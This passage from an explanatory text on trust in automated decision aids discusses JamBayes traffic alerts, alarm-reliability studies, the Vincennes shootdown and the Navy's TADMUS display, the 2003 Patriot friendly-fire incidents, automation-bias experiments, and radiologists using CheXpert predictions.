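Some invented numbers show what this could add. Of 100 forecasts, 75 are right. The system marks 30 as doubtful, of which 12 are right, and leaves 70 unmarked, of which 63 are right. The forecasts are no better than before, but the driver can now give 90% trust to one group and 40% to the other. This makes JamBayes an early attempt to calibrate trust case by case, and to improve what Lee and See call resolution. (Researchers later tried colour-coded confidence signals with doctors.)

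One objection is that anyone who can predict a model's errors should correct them instead of warning drivers about them. Horvitz and colleagues agreed that better forecasts were the more important goal, and had begun testing *boosting*, which trains further models on the cases an earlier one got wrong. But some errors occur because no sensor has picked up the relevant information, and for those a warning may be the best a designer can offer.

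The question marks applied only to the forecasts of jams. The commuter model had no equivalent, so an exclamation mark looked the same whether or not the system had good reason to think a driver would be surprised. Horvitz and colleagues noted that the commuter model could still be validated against real users.

The researchers called the feedback on question marks positive but informal. They did not measure whether drivers relied less on marked forecasts, or whether people who received surprise alerts left at better times, chose better routes or spent less time in traffic. The service had 2,500 daily users, so people found it worth opening.

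### What false alerts do to trust

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied how people respond when many alerts are false. Students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers while they worked on another task. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Participants first practised with the alarm and then learned its exact record.

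In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 people ignored at least 90% of them. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was often sensible, because participants lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless response. In a real plant, a missed fault could be far worse than a needless response.

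In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Checking reduced their output in the other task to about 61 orders in the groups with the least reliable alarms, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, most people kept checking even when each check took about 14 seconds, but in a fourth, extra workload did affect the result.

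Evidence from air traffic control fits this pattern. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five American facilities that warned of aircraft getting too close to each other. They found that 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the aircraft themselves, so they had their own evidence for judging whether an alert was true.

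A JamBayes user could check an alert about a current surprise by looking at the traffic map. An alert about a future surprise was harder to check, because the map would still show normal traffic at that bottleneck. The driver's situation is then closer to that of the students in the first experiment, and the alerts may be false more often than true. The comparison is only approximate, because a driver deciding when to leave work has more time than a student with five seconds per container.

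The effect of an unneeded alert on drivers' trust also depends on why it went off. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested collision warnings in a driving simulator. They separated false alarms, which went off at random and made no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which responded to a real situation that the driver did not consider dangerous. False alarms reduced drivers' trust and their tendency to heed later warnings, while the context that came with unnecessary alarms increased both. This distinction matters in practice because about half of the forward-collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary, as Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms*. It also suggests that a traffic service should name the cause of an alert. If the alert says "crash on the bridge" instead of showing only an exclamation mark,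 a driver who finds the road clear can still see why it came.

### One commuter for everyone

JamBayes used a generic commuter model, so its alerts did not reflect what each driver knew. It would not warn someone who had moved to Seattle last week about a bridge that jams every weekday at five, even though the jam would surprise them. A baseball fan who knew the season's schedule would get alerts about jams they had already planned around. Horvitz and colleagues suggested letting users set their own threshold for surprise or choose among several commuter models, including one for people who follow sport. But choosing a model would still not account for what a driver had heard on the radio that morning.

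The newcomer's problem is worse if they take silence as reassurance. With 50 surprises per 1,000 moments, about 928 moments pass without an alert, and 25 of those still precede a surprise. Silence lowers the chance of a surprise from 5% to 2.7%, and it is no evidence about the jams that happen every day. But people readily rely on silence. In the three groups of Manzey and colleagues' first experiment where silence was right at least 86% of the time, every participant almost always took no action when the alarm was quiet.

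JamBayes limited the harm by offering alerts alongside a complete traffic map. The newcomer could open the map and see the jam on the bridge, or ask for alerts about ordinary congestion as well.

In November 2025, Google announced that Google Maps would tell Android users in the United States about closures and heavy jams ahead even when they were not using it to navigate. On its help page, Google calls these "unexpected disruptions" and says the app may also warn people a day before a concert near a route they often travel. Neither the announcement nor the help page describes a model of what the driver expects, and a disruption can be unexpected simply because nobody scheduled it. Waze, another Google app, now suggests routes based on a driver's previous trips, so someone who prefers highways sees highway routes first. Records of those trips could also help distinguish a newcomer from someone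 who has crossed the bridge every weekday for years.

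## The US Navy's decision display built on how officers reason

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. They thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's system had tracked it climbing steadily since take-off, and that information was on their consoles.

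### A climbing airliner and reports of a descent

The airliner left an airport that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the recordings of Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, and compared the recordings with what the crew remembered. Each row below gives a different operator's memory.

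| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 miles, at missile impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories probably formed after the attack. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, an altitude the airliner reached 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. But faulty memory can't explain everything, because the captain heard reports of a descent before he fired. The altitudes he received were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who relayed data over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Twenty to thirty seconds later, the captain decided to fire.

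The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with an identification code. Aircraft answer radio queries with such codes, and one operator saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the answer may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. For the airliner, Aegis recorded only the code that the control tower had told the pilot to use.

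The crew also had reason to expect an F-14. Iran had just moved some to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during another sea battle. The airliner was heading towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings. After taking advice from Navy medical staff, the investigators concluded that the coordinator had probably unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario he already believed. They called this "scenario fulfillment". It is an extreme case of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that supports an existing belief.

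Other people could have caught the mistake. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but passed on the reports without looking at it. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes*, with Aegis, had better information.

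The captain of the *Sides* therefore trusted Aegis too much, or at least trusted that its users were reading it. On the *Vincennes* the problem was closer to relying on Aegis too little. The investigators thought Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of information.

There are other possible explanations for the reports of a descent besides scenario fulfillment. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or that he read out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. The Naval History and Heritage Command blames a reused track number. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the *Sides* had given it. The computer reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots,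 which was true of the jet.

The official timeline partly supports this account. About one to two minutes before the captain fired, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been about 380. The crew's expectations may still explain why nobody questioned that figure.

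The display made all of these errors easier. The captain and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed. These screens could not show altitude as it changed. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read its altitude on a smaller console and compare it with an earlier reading from memory. Operators could also label aircraft on the large screens, and one had labelled the airliner "F-14", so the screens showed the crew's own conclusion without the altitude reading that contradicted it.

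Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But he recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

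### Drawing out what officers know

The Navy's longer-term response was a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how stress affects decisions and built a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer who works alongside them. They also had in mind the opposite error, made in 1987 when the captain of the USS *Stark* judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire. The aircraft attacked and members of the crew died, so a display that simply made officers slower to shoot would not have solved the problem.

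Vista had ranked actions by their expected scores. The TADMUS team thought that listing options, weighting them and adding up scores took too long in combat and was not how experts worked. They turned to *naturalistic decision making*, the study of how experienced people decide in their normal jobs. Much of this expertise is tacit, so asking officers for their rules would have missed a lot of it. *Cognitive task analysis* uncovers it indirectly, by breaking real cases down into individual decisions and working out what the person noticed and inferred at each one.

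Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe an analysis in which Kaempf, Wolf and Miller identified 183 decisions in 14 incidents involving command-level officers on Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was going on and 80 were choices about what to do. Officers meant only 20 of the 80 as a final course of action. They made the others to gather information, manage resources or move into a better position. They compared several options in just 5% of their choices about what to do.

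They made about 87% of their judgements about the situation by matching its features to something familiar. This is the first step in a *recognition-primed decision*. Recognising a situation brings to mind what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what worked last time. If the usual response seems doubtful, the expert imagines carrying it out, then adjusts it or considers the next most typical one. For example, an officer who recognises the flight path of an airliner leaving a nearby airport expects the plane to keep climbing and knows that watching it will probably be enough.

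Officers used *explanation-based reasoning* for the remaining 13%, building a story to account for the evidence. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the idea from research on jurors, who arrange testimony into a story that determines their verdict. An officer might do the same with an aircraft that flies like an airliner but ignores radio calls. It could be an airliner whose pilot is listening to another frequency, or an attacker posing as an airliner. Each story needs an assumption to explain the facts that don't fit.

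These percentages come from a small set of incidents, and analysts had to decide which kind of reasoning each judgement involved. They also describe how officers reasoned, not how often they were right. The *Vincennes* crew arguably made a recognition-primed decision, since the aircraft matched the pattern of the April battle.

The researchers also watched six pairs of officers each work through four simulated scenarios, which lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest. On average, the officers took only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. They mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Experienced officers therefore made the same kinds of mistakes as the *Vincennes*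 crew even when no lives were at risk.

### The display, panel by panel

The prototype's user model was a general theory of how officers reason and what they tend to forget. It did not estimate what a particular officer had noticed. The designers chose not to filter the data, partly because officers wanted access to the raw readings before they fired. This avoided the risk of hiding a fact because the officer was wrongly assumed to know it. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe six panels, with those for quick decisions at the top of the screen.

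The **track summary** gave the selected aircraft's current range, course, speed and altitude, clearly labelled and aligned. It also showed whether the system had assessed the aircraft as a threat or non-threat, which created a risk that officers would trust a wrong classification, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003.

The **track profile** drew the aircraft's path on a graph of altitude against range, along with the reach of its weapons and the ship's, to help officers recognise a familiar pattern. With the Navy's existing displays, an officer had to remember that contact 7022 was at 14,000 feet a minute ago, read that it was now at 10,000, and subtract. The graph showed this descent as a falling line, and would have shown Flight 655's climb as a rising one.

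Beneath it, the **response manager** listed planned actions, such as sending a warning or pointing a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A bar for each action showed the earliest and latest ranges at which it would be useful, and a moving pointer showed the aircraft's current range. Colours distinguished completed actions from those still to do. The list helped officers with the second half of recognition, recalling the usual response, so they did not have to keep the actions in their heads. To avoid encouraging a "checklist mentality", the designers also showed the reason for each action's timing.

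The **comparison to normal values** was the most literal version of feature matching. It compared eight of the aircraft's characteristics with typical values for threats and non-threats, and used coloured squares to mark each as a fit, a misfit or unknown.

The **basis for assessment** supported story-building. For a given assessment, such as "threat", it listed the supporting evidence, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Officers could then look at the case for a different assessment. For an aircraft like Flight 655, the case for "threat" might have included its take-off from a military airfield, its course towards the ship and its silence on the radio. Under counter-evidence would have come its steady climb and its position inside a civilian air corridor. One assumption would have been that it was carrying a weapon. (Some recent AI interfaces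 also set out evidence for and against an answer.)

The sixth panel, a **priority list with alerts**, ranked all the contacts that needed attention and gave the next action for each. It was meant to stop officers from fixating on one aircraft and forgetting the rest.

Officers wanted to use these panels in different ways. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, interviewed experienced officers about an earlier design and sorted them into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users". One reluctant user preferred a version without the window for building explanations. A display based on a single theory of how officers reason can work well for the average officer but poorly for some others.

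### Eight teams in a simulator

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the main test. Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions. Many contacts appeared within a short time, and many had unclear intentions. Each team completed two missions with only the Navy's existing displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order.

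Observers checking once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. To measure how well the teams understood what was happening, the researchers stopped at set points to ask them which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission. By the end there was no clear difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious.

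Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Teams issued about as many warnings with the prototype as without it, and pointed fire-control radar at aircraft about as often. Some of the experts thought warnings and radar use were poor measures of performance, because an officer who understands the situation well may sensibly avoid provoking an aircraft.

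The teams also talked less, mainly because they needed to ask each other for sensor data less often. About a fifth of their messages were attempts to clear something up. With the prototype, a smaller share of these concerned speed, altitude or electronic signals, which the prototype displayed. The share about a contact's position on the map stayed the same, as the researchers had predicted, because the tested version was not linked to the map. This pattern is good evidence that the officers were using the displayed information.

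The prototype therefore seems to have helped experts find threats sooner. It is harder to tell how much of that came from its theory of how officers reason. Teams using it had an extra screen with labelled data, graphs and reminders, and a plainer screen with the same information might also have helped. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately.

The comparison to normal values was designed around feature matching, which accounted for 87% of officers' judgements, yet officers disliked the comparison and did not use it as intended. This result fits the theory poorly, and the researchers dropped the comparison from the next version. Experts who recognise patterns themselves may have little use for a panel that does the matching for them. The officers seem to have got more from the track profile, which laid out the pattern and left them to recognise it.

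### Whether counter-evidence offset the experts' errors

Experts can quickly read a display that follows their habits because they don't have to translate it into their own way of thinking. But such a display can also make a wrong first impression form faster and feel more certain. Morrison and colleagues wrote that an aircraft's plotted history "primes" an officer to recognise its likely mission. That helps if the officer has the right pattern in mind, but an officer who has already decided that an aircraft is attacking could use the weapon ranges and the next action on the list to prepare to shoot it down.

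The designers intended the "basis for assessment" panel to offset this. They had some reason for optimism, because Tolcott and Marvin had found that Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when a display made clear how uncertain the enemy's location was. The officers in the simulator also rated the panel highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft.

Those ratings are opinions, however, and the test did not measure whether the panel changed anyone's mind. The published results do not compare how often teams with and without the prototype attacked harmless aircraft or abandoned a mistaken assessment. Prompt action against real threats is a poor substitute measure, because a crew that saw threats everywhere would also score well on it. A direct test would have given teams a misleading early clue, then contradictory evidence, and compared how many changed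 their assessment with and without the panel.

The officers may also have had too little time to use the basis for assessment. It was in the lower half of the screen, and both the commanding officers and the tactical action officers mostly used the upper half. The researchers expected it to help most when evidence conflicted and officers had time to think. The *Vincennes* crew had plenty of conflicting evidence but very little time.

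Even an officer who reads the counter-evidence has to decide how much it should count. In an invented example, a crew thinks an aircraft is four times as likely to be a fighter as an airliner. They then learn that it is climbing, which they consider ten times as likely for an airliner leaving the airport as for an attacking fighter. The odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of a fighter to 4 to 10, so the chance that it is a fighter drops from 80% to about 29%. On a list, the climb would be one entry against three or four supporting the threat, so an officer who only counted entries would wrongly conclude that the aircraft was probably a fighter.

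In the second version of the prototype, every readout had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. This simpler feature might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* more, because an officer could read the arrow without considering any alternative story. The second version also added a map, so that officers no longer had to match contacts across separate displays, and it kept the basis for assessment.

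The researchers were testing this version in 1996. *Tactical Decision Making Environments*, by Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, then looked at tracking officers' eye movements as a way to evaluate it. Hutchins and colleagues had meanwhile proposed pairing the display with training in critical thinking. Officers would practise questioning their own assessments and finding other explanations for the same facts, and a modified basis for assessment would give them feedback. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, set out plans to study the display and training together in the programme's last phase.

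## The Patriot missile shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a crew watches a screen while a computer classifies what the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

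The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

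The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to answer the identification signal. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

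The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for returning without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. If the Tornado's IFF had lost power, that query might have gone unanswered too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay and could not see the wider air picture.

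### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a "second look" before anything launched. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

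On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

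The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from US Central Command. In that account, one battery and the command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and seconds later a second battery did too. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how a jet came to look like a much faster missile, but Hawley's false track would explain it. The two accounts conflict on whether the officer meant to fire. Neither gives the time available or mentions an IFF query.

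The second battery's report may have provided little confirmation. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Jeffrey Ding (2024) describes how Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Suppose each battery shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. Both will show one at the same time only once in a million observations if their errors are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same interference causes both errors.

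### One enemy missile for every 4,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

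If exactly one million such observations had led to two shootings, the system would have handled friendly aircraft correctly 99.9998% of the time. But American batteries fired on only 11 targets in the war, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly. A crew could therefore work with Patriot for months without seeing a serious error and still have good reason to doubt it when it recommended firing.

Patriot's accuracy also differed by type of target. Of the ten targets it classified as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only target it classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. Crews therefore had no reason to trust one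 classification less than the other, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

An unanswered IFF query was also weak evidence that a target was hostile. If one coalition flight in a thousand had faulty equipment, about 41 friendly flights would have been unable to answer, compared with nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Board reported that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

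### How crews came to trust the system

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit. Patriot operated in lower, more crowded airspace, and its rules worked badly in ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

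This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, in Hawley's words, and complacency led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. There had been warnings, including anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Ding describes a software timing error that let a missile through to a barracks, where it killed 28 soldiers. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the known dangers of automation, but the Army went on to reduce the experience and training of Patriot crews.

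The training that remained taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. An Army board later criticised its "rote drills", which gave crews little practice in questioning the system's classifications.

The screen gave the crew little reason to doubt the classification. The published accounts describe a symbol for the type of threat, but they mention no marker of uncertainty like the question marks that JamBayes put on some of its forecasts. A confidence score based on the classification criteria might not have helped, because the Tornado met all of them. A useful warning would have had to draw on Patriot's past mistakes, such as those in the operational tests.

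Patriot's designers also assumed that its users could monitor the computer and overrule it when it was wrong. The general in charge of air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably.

### Was it automation bias?

The Army Research Laboratory's team reviewed the shootings in 2004 and found two main causes. Developers had automated whatever they could without considering what this would demand of operators, and crews had shown automation bias. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sets out these findings. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

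The term "automation bias" fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less well than it fits Skitka's students, who followed wrong instructions despite having accurate gauges on the same screen. The Patriot crew did make a check, and the result agreed with the computer. They do not seem to have had any display that could have identified the aircraft as a Tornado. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if an organisation tells people in its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an individual operator's bias.

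Each of the other explanations calls for a different remedy:

| Explanation | Evidence from 2003 | What it implies for design |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classification rules | The Tornado met criteria written for missiles worldwide | Fit the rules to the local threat, at the risk of missing an unexpected weapon |
| Poor links to other units | The Tornado's attackers lacked the wider air picture | Share tracks and IFF codes, and show whether matching reports are independent |
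| Too little time | The crew had about a minute | Make the important decisions in advance, such as where aircraft can fly safely |
| Automation bias | Training taught crews to trust the system | Train on false alarms and make contrary evidence easy to find |

Ding traces the root cause further back, to a development process that asked for operators' feedback only when it was too late to change the basic design. On this view, even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications.

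That is largely convincing for the Tornado, but the British inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore probably have avoided the mistake by waiting, without working out what the target was, although waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. A display could have shown the last safe moment to fire, much as the Navy's prototype showed the latest useful range for each action. Faulty rules and missing information best explain why the crew believed they were under attack, and their training helps explain why they didn't use more of the minute they had.

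In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting, the officer had the wrong mental model of the system. Scepticism about the missile track might have prevented the order, but a clear warning that "ready" now meant "fire" would have prevented it too.

### What changed afterwards

Patriot later gained a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. This served the same purpose as the standby setting, without the risk that readying a launcher would fire it. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the computer's classifications. For the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after take-off.

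The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with changes to software, displays and training. Its public summary did not specify what the new displays should show. The Board also recommended safe return corridors, which would protect aircraft without requiring a crew to recognise each one in time.

Hawley's team wanted longer training built around difficult cases. A trial of this training with soldiers from a Patriot unit had positive results, but the Army did little to adopt it. In 2017, Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

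After the second shooting, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley pointed out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### Does experience with AI help?

If better training can prevent misplaced trust, its designers need to know what kind of knowledge helps. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether general experience with AI affects how much people rely on it in a security task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.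 The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

People with the least AI background (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

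The curve is weaker evidence about overreliance than it looks, because it includes changes towards both right and wrong answers. It also rests on few people at the top end, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index and only 25 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. However, there was some sign of better judgement among people who had done badly in practice. In this group, the share of consequential changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

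Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for differences between the groups, such as practice scores and AI background.

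The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer, and the public did so in 45.1%. Both groups made this mistake far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Training people to resist bad advice may therefore not reduce underreliance.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not test this directly. AI background did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against a simple explanation based on AI knowledge. The surveys were also three years apart. Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than as still in testing (4.6%). Giving more weight to a tested system's advice would be sensible in practice, but in this experiment the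 description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Survey respondents also faced no danger from a missile if they waited too long.

Friendly fire can also have causes other than misplaced trust in a computer. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the shooting was entirely avoidable and followed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights. The commanding officer had "low situational awareness", and the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain it.

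## Chest X-rays and what an AI reading adds to a radiologist's own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on past cases in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* and found that good AI predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the computer against, whereas a radiologist reading a chest X-ray with an AI prediction has several minutes, the image and often the patient's history.

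The cases came from 324 patients at Stanford's hospital. Radiologists read some X-rays with nothing else, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's history (doctors' notes, vital signs and lab results) and some with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. Beforehand, the radiologists learned how accurate CheXpert had been and saw its output for 50 example patients. For each X-ray, they gave their own probability for each condition and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

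Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the X-rays and the histories. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked. When radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's shrank by 18.3%, but they got no measurably closer to the panel and took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4.0%, although some of that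 may be because the panel had seen the same history.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. CheXpert's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and harmed the readings of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Ordinary inconsistency could explain part of that last result, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. It can't explain the harm from intermediate predictions, because that comparison sorted cases by CheXpert's prediction, not by the radiologist's answer.

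### Too little weight, and sometimes in the wrong direction

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. They fitted this formula:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Taking the logarithm of the odds means that separate pieces of evidence can be added. For an ideal reader, b and d both equal 1, and "evidence from the AI" covers only what the prediction adds to the reader's own view.

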